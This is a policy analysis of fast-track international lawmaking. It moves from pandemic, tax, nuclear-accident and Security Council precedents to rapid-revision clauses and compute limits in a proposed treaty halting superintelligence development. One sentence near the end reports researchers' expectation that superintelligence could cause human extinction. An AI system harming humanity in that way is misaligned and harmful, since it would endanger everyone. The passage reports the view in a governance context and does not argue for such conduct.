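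Governments show little sign of hurry. After the September meeting, a few delegations told the Third World Network, a campaign group, that governments saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Tedros told the November meeting, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time." Member states ended that meeting by renewing their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

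Even then the agreement needs 60 ratifications, which could take years (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to enter into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, about nine years after the start of COVID-19. The resolution that adopted the agreement urges states to act in line with it voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes first. This request is political and much weaker than provisional application.

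Once the agreement is in force, the conference can choose a fast-track opt-out procedure, with a six-month deadline, for procedural, scientific, technical or administrative annexes. Other changes need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments seem unlikely to agree to treat the benefit-sharing annex as technical, given how hard they have fought over it.

### The UN tax convention and its early protocols

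Governments negotiating a UN convention on international tax cooperation are writing its first two protocols alongside it to avoid a delay between the two. One protocol covers taxes on cross-border services, including digital ones, from which a company can earn a great deal in a country without having an office there. The other covers preventing and resolving tax disputes.

African governments, led by Nigeria, started the process with a UN resolution in 2022. They argued that poorer countries had too little say when the OECD wrote the existing rules. A committee agreed on terms of reference in August 2024, and the General Assembly then set up the current negotiating body (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The terms require at least three sessions a year and final texts in late 2027. If the negotiators keep to this schedule, they will produce a convention and two protocols about five years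 after the first resolution. The climate negotiators took roughly seven years from the start of formal talks to Kyoto.

The UN released the first complete drafts of both protocols on 20 July 2026 and a draft convention the next day, according to EY (2026). Delegates reviewed them in New York in August. A revised convention followed on 16 November, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* criticizes it for leaving several of the most important questions open. The sixth session began in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions are due in 2027.

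IISD, a think tank that follows the UN tax convention talks, reports in *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) that delegates at the August session were still arguing over whether the convention's aims belonged in its articles or only in its preamble. They were already disagreeing over whether the services protocol should tax a company's gross receipts or its net profit. Many OECD countries wanted binding arbitration among the options for settling disputes, and African governments opposed it even as an option. Delegates on both sides seemed to like a draft rule that ranks a service's connections to different countries, so that only one of them can claim the income as its source.

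The negotiators on the services protocol can also decide by majority if they fail to reach consensus. When the official leading the talks reminded delegates of this, some European governments asked to choose which provisions would apply to which of their existing tax treaties. A majority can finish a text on time but cannot make the minority ratify it. Eight governments, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted against the terms of reference in 2024, and the United States has since announced that it will reject the outcome (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Most of the largest digital companies are American, and a protocol without the United States would leave in place existing US tax treaties with the parties, which limit what the parties can tax.

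If the services protocol is not ready by late 2027, governments could still adopt the convention without it, as they did with the ozone convention in 1985. WHO's members gave up that option when they made signing the Pandemic Agreement conditional on its annex.

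## Binding rules made soon after a disaster or attack

More than six years after COVID-19 began, governments are still negotiating the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. Governments have acted faster after other shocks. They began to apply the agreement behind the International Energy Agency 13 months after the 1973 oil crisis started, and the ship security code became binding 34 months after the attacks of September 2001. A treaty on reporting nuclear accidents entered into force six months after the Chernobyl explosion. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council required every UN member to act against terrorist financing.

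### Two treaties five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout, so other countries lost more than two days they could have used to prepare.

In May 1986 the governors of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, called for two treaties, one on notifying other states of accidents and one on helping after them. Government experts drafted both in about four weeks that summer. A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987.

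The experts could start from agreed technical language, though governments had not made it binding. According to a note in the IAEA's *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the agency had written guidelines on emergency assistance in 1983 and on reportable events and information exchange in 1984. The agency also provided the experts with a meeting place and staff and served as depositary for both treaties, so nobody had to negotiate a new institution.

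The rules on entry into force were unusually easy to meet. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the treaty took effect 30 days after three states had consented, and a state could consent simply by signing. Three states must have consented almost at once. Allowing consent by signature probably mattered more than the low threshold. The Council of Europe's AI convention had only one ratification by late 2026, so even a threshold of three would not have brought it into force.

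States that needed a parliamentary vote could declare that they would apply the convention provisionally in the meantime. Gómez Robledo cites the two Chernobyl treaties as cases where urgency led governments to include such a clause.

The duties were also light. After an accident that could affect another country, a state must tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where, and then send the information they need to protect people. Without an accident, it has to do little more than name a contact point that is always available. Few governments wanted to defend the Soviet silence, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself called for an early warning system in May.

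When the notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, it bound only the first three states. The Soviet Union ratified it that December and the United States in 1988. In the autumn of 1986, a political promise covered the largest nuclear programmes, as all five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities.

### What the treaties left out, and how notification has worked

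Those statements were needed because the convention's list of facilities and activities does not mention nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside its scope but do not have to. Even for a civilian reactor, the duty to notify applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it does. That state must report "forthwith", but the convention sets no limit in hours, unlike the WHO health regulations. It also sets no penalty for silence, and a state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins.

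Governments left reactor safety to a later treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994 and which entered into force in 1996, ten years after the accident. They had agreed within months on a duty to warn each other, but they took far longer to agree on rules for how each country runs its own power plants.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 tested the notification arrangements. The IAEA was publishing information from the Japanese authorities within hours of the earthquake, a great improvement on 1986. But its head, Yukiya Amano, complained about the flow of information and flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more. In April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea objected that Japan had not told it in advance. Japan answered that the release broke no international obligation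 because it would not significantly harm other countries. The treaty covers only releases of significance to another state, so that answer is hard to challenge.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, but no government reported a release. In 2019 Olivier Masson of France's nuclear safety institute and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Too little reached other countries to hurt anyone there, so there may have been no breach. Still, as with the hidden CFC-11 production in China, other countries learned of the release from instruments independent of the responsible government.

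Fukushima did not lead to a quick treaty. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the nuclear safety convention that would have set stricter requirements for reactor design, including at existing plants. In February 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Governments were willing to act after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the Swiss proposal could have cost plant owners a lot of money, while the 1986 treaties cost almost nothing.

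### How the Security Council can bind every state

The Security Council can bind states without seeking each one's consent, because UN members agreed in the Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, to carry out the Council's decisions. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two years, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

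Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council decide that something threatens the peace and then order measures against it, including measures short of force under Article 41. For most of its history, the Council used this power to respond to particular conflicts, for instance by ordering sanctions against one country. In 2001 it used the power to impose general duties on every state, with no end date, much as a legislature would.

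### Resolution 1373 on terrorist financing

The United States drafted resolution 1373 and its allies sponsored it, according to *Taking Stock* (Musmeci, 2023), a study of the UN Security Council's legislative resolutions. The Council consulted privately and held no open debate, so most UN members had no chance to comment. The official record of the Council's *4385th meeting* (2001) shows that the session on 28 September ran from 9.55 to 10 p.m. All fifteen members voted in favour, and none gave a speech.

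The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) prints the full text of the resolution, which requires states to control their borders, make it a crime to fund terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt such acts, and deny those people safe haven. Other measures, such as joining the existing treaties on terrorism, begin with "calls upon" and are not binding.

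Many of the financing rules in Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 convention that only four states had joined when the resolution was adopted. The resolution applied these rules to all states at once and in places went further. Hinojosa-Martínez points out in *A Critical Assessment of the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 1373* that the convention required states to freeze money meant for attacks, while the resolution covers all the funds of the people involved and of entities they control. The convention now has 188 parties, which Musmeci credits to the resolution.

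The sponsors left out a definition of terrorism because they wanted a quick vote and UN members had been arguing over the definition for years. Each government could therefore decide whom the new crimes covered.

The Council gave states 90 days to report to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all Council members. By January 2002 the committee had heard from 117 countries, according to UN News' *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee making ‘excellent progress,’ Chair reports* (2002). According to a UN Security Council record, Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council that month that the reports were taking up more than a quarter of the Secretariat's resources for documents. Within about 18 months every UN member had filed a first report, which Hinojosa-Martínez calls an unprecedented success.

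Later rounds went less well. CBS News' *58 Nations Miss Terror Deadline* reports that the committee named 58 states that had not sent a second or third report by the end of October 2003. Almost all were developing countries, though the list included Sweden.

Governments wrote the first reports themselves, and the committee's ten experts could not check them on the ground. In 2004 the Council set up an office of about 40 staff, which had visited 75 countries by the end of 2012. As the committee's questions became more detailed, some governments grew uncomfortable with having their weaknesses made public, and in 2007 the committee stopped publishing country reports. Under the assessment system it adopted instead, each state chooses whether other states may see its results.

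Hinojosa-Martínez describes mixed progress. Most states improved their laws, but the committee's 2011 survey found that the vast majority still did not freeze funds preventively and that most lacked the expertise to investigate terrorist financing. The committee had relied on advice and technical help, with no sanctions for states that fell short. Its staff also named overly broad definitions of terrorism in national laws as a main concern, because governments can use them as an excuse to restrict speech or repress political opposition. The resolution did not define terrorism, which probably made such laws easier to pass.

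The rule took 17 days to adopt but was still only partly in operation ten years later. Acting through the Council avoided the wait for ratification, but it could not provide the trained investigators and working courts needed to carry out the rule.

### Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction

Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers. States must pass laws against private possession and trafficking, secure the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. Unlike resolution 1373, it filled a gap in the existing weapons treaties, which mostly dealt with governments.

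No single attack prompted Security Council Resolution 1540. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's nuclear smuggling network a few months later strengthened his case. The permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members in March 2004. On 22 April the Council held an open meeting where other governments could comment, and six days later it adopted the resolution unanimously.

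| | Nuclear notification convention | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | US proposal, 23 September 2003 |
| Adopted | 26 September 1986 | 28 September 2001 | 28 April 2004 |
| First bound | Three states, 27 October 1986 | All UN members, on adoption | All UN members, on adoption |
| Time until binding | 6 months | 17 days | 7 months |
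| First reports due | None required | Within 90 days | Within 6 months |

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had filed a first report and 157 had named a contact point, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The number of reporting states was the same in August 2025, when 48 states had sent in national plans, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*.

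These figures do not measure compliance. The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's members, records each state's laws and controls in a standard grid, relying mostly on the state's own reports. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) cites the committee's 2016 review, which covered 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each UN member. On its *1540 Matrices* page, the committee describes the grids as "not a tool for measuring compliance". They help it match states that need assistance with states that can offer it.

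Politics within the committee slow the work further. In March 2026, its group of experts had only six of its nine positions filled, and any one Council member can block the experts' proposed activities. Russia wants the group under strict direction. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee must finish its next full review by December 2027.

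### Fifteen states legislating for everyone

Most governments did not object to resolution 1373, partly because nobody had asked them and partly because of the sympathy that followed the attacks. But several objected at the open meeting on resolution 1540. India criticised the Council's tendency "to assume new and wider powers of legislation" and refused to accept duties from treaties it had never joined. Nepal described the draft as "something tantamount to a treaty by its fiat". Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gives the Council no authority to legislate. These objections had some support in the Charter's text, which gives the job of encouraging the development of international law to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote.

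Other governments accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria and the Philippines, both Council members that year, called it exceptional and voted for it. Switzerland thought the Council should legislate only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need.

Lawyers have split in much the same way. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) notes that lawyers long assumed there was no international legislature. He argues that the Council must be able to address general as well as specific threats, provided its measures have a genuine link to peace and security. Musmeci sides with the critics and thinks urgency cannot justify bypassing states' free consent to treaties. Hinojosa-Martínez accepts the Council's power to legislate but would limit it to imminent threats and to rules with overwhelming support. He would also interpret costly duties, such as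 effective border controls, as duties to improve, because many states could not fully meet them.

The veto strengthens this objection. A permanent member can never be bound by a resolution it opposes, and it can use the Council's power for its own benefit. In 2002 the United States blocked the renewal of a peacekeeping mission in Bosnia until the Council adopted resolution 1422. The resolution gave peacekeepers from countries outside the new International Criminal Court, including the United States, a one-year exemption from investigation by the court. Canada, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa protested in writing that July. The Council renewed the exemption once and dropped it in 2004.

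Supporters of resolution 1540 point to the open meeting and the later renewals, the latest of which extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. The renewals are weak evidence that states outside the Council accepted the resolution, because the Council itself voted for them, though with different elected members. The open meeting took place six days before the vote, which left little time to change a text that the permanent members had spent months negotiating. The 185 reports, including those from India and Pakistan, are better evidence that states outside the Council came to accept the resolution.

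Chesterman (2006), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, reports that at a 2004 panel the lawyer Thomas Franck proposed requiring the Council to consult regional groups before it adopts general obligations. Chesterman adds that the Council relies on states to carry out its decisions, and that they can ignore it if it goes too far. In his view, qualities such as small size and quick action make the Council a good police officer but are faults in a legislator.

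Musmeci and Wang seem to disagree about what has happened since. Musmeci finds that governments widely welcomed four further legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019 on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Wang, writing in 2025, finds that the Council has largely avoided legislating for a decade because of the resistance to resolution 1540. The two accounts are compatible if governments accept this kind of law-making mainly for terrorism, and Musmeci concludes that they are less willing to support it on other subjects.

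### The vetoes of the United States and China

The United States and China, where companies train most of the strongest AI models, both hold a veto on the Security Council. If neither vetoed a rule after an AI disaster, the Council could bind all 193 UN members within days. Resolution 1540 would be a natural model, since it restricts private groups and does not limit the permanent members' own arsenals. Limiting what American or Chinese companies may build would require a much larger concession from the two governments, and either could veto it.

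The Council's response to other emergencies has depended heavily on relations between its permanent members. In 2014 it adopted a resolution on Ebola within a month of a request for international action. In March 2020 the UN Secretary-General called for a worldwide ceasefire because of COVID-19, but the Council did not support the call until 1 July, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention WHO.

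In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, and China abstained. Russia's own draft on weapons in space failed the following month. Some proposals for AI agreements try to avoid this kind of deadlock by agreeing on crisis plans in advance.

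## What speed costs in consent and compliance

The Security Council can bind 193 states within days because 178 of them have no vote. The other fast procedures also save time by removing a step at which a government or parliament could refuse, or by counting silence as agreement. Critics expect this to cause problems later because governments may resent a rule they never accepted and may also ignore it.

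### Two meanings of legitimacy

Lawyers discuss the first of these costs as a question of legitimacy, the quality that gives an institution a right to have its decisions followed even by those who disagree. States can defend a rule as legitimate because each of them consented to it or because the procedure was fair, with notice, open debate and known voting rules. They can also defend it by its results, if it deals with the problem they made it for.

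A rule can do well on consent and badly on results, or the reverse. The shipping safety amendments of the 1960s could bind only governments that had accepted them, which is ideal for consent, but none took effect. The Security Council adopted its rules on terrorist financing in five minutes without a debate, so their defenders have to justify them mostly by their results.

*The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky, 1999) suggests that an international institution can be seen as legitimate without having much success, but that abject failure undermines its legitimacy.

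### Whether consent in advance is enough

The usual defence of a fast procedure is that every state agreed to it when joining the treaty. Bodansky distinguishes general consent to the rules for making new law from specific consent to a particular rule of conduct. A state that joined the Montreal Protocol gave general consent to adjustments, but it may never have given specific consent to the deadline for ending its CFC production.

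Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, calls an obligation nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise accepted that obligation, even if the state earlier gave general consent to the process that created it. He reasons that a government that accepted a voting procedure can often still disregard the result, because international law has nothing like a national police force. He also cites the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

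Tomuschat's phrase fits some procedures much better than others. General consent seems a good defence of a narrow power but a poor defence of a broad one. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol can foresee what an adjustment will look like, since adjustments can change only dates and figures for chemicals already on the list. Governments that joined the UN in 1945 could hardly have foreseen that the Security Council would write general criminal law in 2001.

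Fast-track procedures can also change who consents on the state's behalf. When an amendment needs ratification, the legislature usually votes. Bodansky pointed out in 1999 that under an opt-out procedure the executive normally decides whether to object, so a standard can take effect without the legislature's explicit approval. The Austrian opposition made much the same complaint about the health regulations in 2025. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, sees the same shift in climate law, where government delegates at yearly conferences agree on the next steps, generally without asking their parliaments.

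In *COPing with Consent*, a 2002 article that Helfer draws on, the lawyer Jutta Brunnée described conferences of the parties as close to global legislatures for single issues. But she found that treaties rarely let a conference change important annexes without a right to opt out, and that the few that do generally require or strongly prefer consensus. On her account, constant meetings partly replace formal consent, because a government that takes part every year finds it harder to resist the direction the others are taking.

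Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* concludes that environmental treaties have not departed significantly from consent, while Helfer writes of its erosion. They disagree less than this suggests, because Helfer is mostly describing what the rules permit, and he accepts that the parties to the Montreal Protocol have always adjusted their limits by consensus.

### What governments do with rules they did not accept

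A government that dislikes an imposed rule can try to renegotiate it, use an escape clause, leave the treaty or simply not comply. Helfer thinks non-compliance will often be the most attractive option. Renegotiation needs the other parties, escape clauses may not cover the case, and leaving is public and forfeits the benefits of membership. Quiet non-compliance has few consequences until somebody notices. Fast procedures therefore seem to bind more states but lead fewer of them to comply.

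He does not think this is inevitable, and his explanation comes from game theory. Suppose a cut in pollution costs a country c and gives each of n countries a benefit b. If b is less than c but n times b is greater than c, every country gains when all of them make the cut, but each does better by leaving it to the others. A rule that binds everyone does not change these costs and benefits, so a reluctant state still has a reason to cheat.

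Terrorist financing works differently because money can move through whichever country has the weakest banking controls, so every country's protection depends largely on that one. A country gains little by doing much more than the others, and if it falls behind, it exposes itself as well as them. Each government therefore has a reason to match the others if it trusts them to act, and an obligation that binds them all on the same day helps create that trust.

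This account explains well why governments accepted resolution 1373 so readily, but they complied less than it predicts. Many willing governments lacked the trained staff to carry out the resolution.

Human rights are the hardest case in Helfer's scheme. International tribunals have sometimes struck out a government's reservation to a human rights treaty and held the government to the clause it had excluded. Other states seldom suffer when a government mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to press it to obey. A 2003 report on the Inter-American human rights system found full compliance in 8 per cent of disputes and partial compliance in 47 per cent. Those figures cover rulings of every kind, so they do not show how much less often governments comply with rulings that go beyond what they agreed to.

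Treaty parties can also make compliance more attractive by attaching private benefits to it. When Mauritania failed to meet its obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties withdrew its developing-country status, and with it the later deadlines and financial help, according to Helfer.

### The price of waiting for everyone

Strict consent rules have drawbacks too. The political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program," under which the least willing party sets the level of ambition when everybody must agree. In March 1989 two dozen governments signed a declaration at The Hague calling for a new environmental authority that could decide without unanimity. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called the declaration's principles radical and said that anything less would not be enough, but governments never created the authority.

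Before the September 2001 attacks, the UN had twelve conventions against terrorism open for voluntary ratification, and only two countries had joined them all. Helfer also cites a statistical study of the conventions negotiated before 1990, which found no significant fall in the average number of attacks after they took effect. Most treaties of this kind required states to change their criminal law, but none had a body to check whether they did.

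Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) argue in *Stagnation and Dynamics in International Lawmaking* that governments are turning away from formal treaties towards informal arrangements. The UN's treaty collection contains 406 multilateral treaties concluded in the 1990s and 262 from the 2000s, a fall of 35 per cent. Bilateral treaties fell by a quarter. States deposited no new multilateral treaty with the UN in 2011, 2012 or 2013. The decline fits the view that consent has become too slow, but governments may also need fewer new treaties once most subjects have one.

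Informal arrangements often bypass parliaments. If strict consent rules push governments towards them, parliaments may end up with less control than a well-designed opt-out would have given them. In *Against Consent* (2011), Andrew Guzman argues more broadly that international law should rely less on each state's agreement.

The best reply to this comes from Jonathan Wiener, who compared voluntary assent to the tortoise and coercive rule-making to the hare. Requiring everyone's consent delays a rule, but it also makes it harder for enthusiasts to push through a bad one. His point is strongest where the science is unsettled, and weaker for rules like the 1960s ship safety amendments, which governments wanted but failed to process.

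### What comparisons of many treaties show

Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, collected 491 amendment procedures from 691 environmental treaties. They found 52 different combinations of rules for adopting a change, bringing it into force and letting states opt in or out, and grouped them into four families, from "hard veto" to "hard majority". Treaties increasingly include an amendment procedure. In most cases, though, every party can still veto the adoption of a change, and this has changed little in recent decades. Where negotiators gave up the veto, they often let outvoted states opt out.

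Many writers on environmental law hold up the Montreal adjustment as a model, but few negotiators have copied it. Unequal power seems to be one reason. Treaties among very unequal states are less likely to have an amendment procedure, and those that have one protect each state's control more closely. Bélanger and Morin infer that dominant states dislike agreements that others can change without them. *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* (Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock 2021) considers weak states, which have reason to fear that a powerful state will abuse its influence in a conference of the parties. Clauses allowing escape or withdrawal reduce that risk.

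Boockmann and Thurner's *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* is an older study of 400 environmental treaties and supplementary texts. It uses the economics of contracts to explain why governments might resist easy amendment even when they expect to agree with the changes. A government that complies with a treaty often makes investments it cannot reverse, such as closing factories. If the others can then reopen the terms, those investments weaken its bargaining position. A government that foresees this may commit to less at the start.

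Boockmann and Thurner found that treaties had become less flexible since the 1970s, which fits the theory if later treaties demanded more irreversible spending. They also found that treaties with easier amendment rules were more likely to have binding arbitration, perhaps because negotiators wanted it in return for giving up a veto. They did not formally test their explanation. Their measure combines amendment rules with arbitration rules, which Bélanger and Morin criticise because it hides what happened to amendments alone. The two studies therefore do not really conflict over whether amendment has become easier.

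The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has done much of the best-known statistical work on treaty design. Her early models dealt with the related choice between a treaty that expires and must be renegotiated and one that runs indefinitely. Renegotiation lets states adapt but takes time and money, so a fixed term is not always worthwhile. Her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, examines withdrawal, escape clauses, monitoring and dispute settlement but seldom mentions amendment, according to Bélanger and Morin.

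These studies cover how governments design treaties much more than whether the treaties work. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled earlier studies across many fields and concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. They also concluded that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to help in other fields. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper on 647 environmental treaties, finds that treaties with provisions restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. Both results suggest that pressure from outside the procedure matters a good deal, so it is risky to credit a treaty's success to its voting rules.

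### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | Typical lag | States refusing | Later compliance | Form of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Montreal Protocol) | 19 to 27 months, and then only for states that ratified | 11 per cent had not ratified the Kigali Amendment after ten years | Nearly all parties met their first HFC targets | Delay in ratifying |
| Montreal adjustment | 7 to 10 months | None, as there is no right to refuse | Nearly complete reporting; some missed deadlines and hidden CFC-11 production | Requests for more time |
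| Tacit acceptance in shipping | 16 months to 5½ years | Few on record; no full count | 86 per cent of ships had approved security plans when the code took effect | Fights before adoption |
| Opt-out under the WHO regulations | 16 to 26 months | 2 per cent for the 2022 changes, 6 per cent for those of 2024 | Too early to judge the 2024 changes | Formal refusals and claims of lost sovereignty |
| WHO emergency declaration | 12 to 350 days | Nothing to refuse, as the advice is not binding | Between a quarter and a third of states exceeded travel advice in 2009 and 2014 | Travel bans and reluctance to report |
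| Provisional application | Same day to a few months | Twelve signatories opted out of the Energy Charter Treaty's clause | Mixed; Russia has not paid the Yukos award | Lawsuits and early exit |
| Security Council resolution | 17 days to 7 months | None, as there is no right to refuse | Every state reported on resolution 1373, but many could not carry it out | Objections to the Council's authority |

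Lags for amendments, adjustments and regulations run from adoption, those for provisional application from signature, those for WHO declarations from the first report of an outbreak, and those for the Security Council from an attack or proposal. The table omits protocols and the treaties that followed Chernobyl because they still needed each state's consent. The compliance column is the weakest because it relies heavily on governments' self-reporting.

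Governments grant fast procedures mainly where they already agree, which may explain why the Montreal adjustment appears in the table as both the fastest way to change a treaty and among the best obeyed. Cromwell Riches, who studied majority voting in international bodies, observed in 1940 that states accepted it only once they had recognised a common interest and settled the basic principles. Helfer reaches the same conclusion about environmental treaties and adds that nobody has tested how such procedures would work among parties that are fundamentally divided.

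If all the parties would have tightened a limit anyway, the procedure only saves them paperwork. High compliance then reflects their willingness to act, and the same procedure might fail badly on a subject that divides them.

The rules may also demand little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states avoid agreements they expect to break. On this view, the test of a rule is how much it changed behaviour. The CFC limits do well by that test because they ended a profitable industry. Counts of filed reports are poor evidence of such change.

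Selection effects can also make a fast mechanism look worse than it is, because it is used in crises. WHO declares emergencies when governments are frightened, and the Security Council legislated on terrorism after attacks had killed thousands of people. A slowly negotiated treaty on either subject might have had an even worse record.

Comparisons within one organisation are more useful than comparisons between rows, because the members and the subject stay roughly constant. Shipping provides the clearest example. Under explicit acceptance, every set of amendments to the 1960 safety convention stalled. After governments gave up that procedure, they amended the successor convention 58 times and its codes and other binding instruments 115 times, according to the IMO count that Bélanger and Morin cite. The ships, the governments and the kinds of rule were much the same, so the change in procedure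 very probably made most of the difference. The comparison is weaker evidence about compliance, because nobody has a comparable count from before the switch.

### Deadlines and parliamentary calendars

Governments may refuse more often when the deadline falls before their parliaments can vote. Refusals rose from four to eleven after WHO's members shortened the deadline. But the later package was also much larger, and the shorter deadline does not explain the whole increase.

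The change could have affected six of the governments that refused, leaving out the four whose refusals were apparently political and the Netherlands, which still had the longer deadline. Of these six, only Germany completed its procedure soon enough to have met the old deadline. The others may have hurried less after refusing, so the shorter period caused between one and six refusals.

MARPOL, the shipping pollution treaty, also allows an objection period of as little as ten months, and objections seem to be rare. Ministries probably have standing powers to update technical rules for ships, so many parliaments don't need to vote. Port inspections also mean that objecting has more serious consequences in shipping than refusing does in health. Short deadlines seem to lead to refusals mainly where a parliament has to vote and refusing has few consequences.

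### Technical procedures and contested decisions

Disputes seem to grow when governments use a technical procedure to move money between countries or to end an activity. The strongest evidence is that one IMO committee adopts costly fuel limits by tacit acceptance but has twice put off the Net-Zero Framework, which includes payments into an international fund.

The Montreal parties avoided this problem in 1990 by leaving the Multilateral Fund to an amendment that each state had to ratify. Disputes about money slow any procedure, as the HFC talks showed, but using a technical procedure adds a second dispute about whether the other parties have the right to decide.

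The 1946 whaling convention lets a three-quarters majority of its commission change catch limits and seasons, and exempts any government that objects in time. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7 under this procedure to set all commercial catch limits to zero. Whaling governments have complained ever since that the majority turned a treaty for managing the industry into one for closing it. Although the vote was lawful, the commission has remained divided for more than forty years.

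### Opt-outs and split rules

The whaling commission also shows how an opt-out can keep an unhappy state from leaving. Norway objected to the ban and kept its objection. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Iceland did not object in 1982, left ten years later, and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure, and it left in 2019. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, and Japan stayed for three decades without an opt-out, partly because it could still hunt under a clause for scientific research.

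In other cases, the right to opt out did not determine whether states stayed. The United States withdrew from WHO even though it could refuse health regulations. No state has left the Montreal Protocol, whose members cannot refuse adjustments. Trade bans and the Multilateral Fund keep them in, so a treaty with strong enough benefits may not need an opt-out.

The drawback of opt-outs, by contrast, is easy to document. The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and its parties have added to the original twelve. A state can declare on joining that additions will bind it only if it ratifies them, which restores explicit acceptance for that state. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of 20 new substances, India eight and China eleven.

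The share of states refusing can therefore be misleading, because it counts every state equally. A gap in Australia's obligations matters less to global exposure than one in China's or India's, because those countries have far larger chemical industries. Similarly, the 6 per cent of parties that refused the 2024 health amendments included the United States.

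## Rapid-change clauses in proposed AI agreements

Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect. Researchers have proposed AI agreements that could change much faster, and a few have drafted the clauses. Governments have not negotiated any of these texts, so they can be judged only by their wording and by the record of the older treaties their drafters drew on.

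*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed text. Its fifteen draft articles would have the United States and China lead a halt, possibly for decades, in progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. The institute's researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods.

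### Limits that one official could change at once

The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. States would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The upper limit is deliberately low, as the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model.

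Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so fixed limits like these would allow stronger models every year. They propose slowing this by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and they want a way to revise both the limits and the research restrictions quickly.

That job would go to a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. An Executive Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall them. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the technical body.

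| What changes | Who decides | When it takes effect | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits, definitions and inspection methods | Technical body | No waiting period in the text | Veto by any council member |
| Training limits, size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or research restrictions, in urgent cases | Director-General | At once | Lapses after 30 days unless the council approves |
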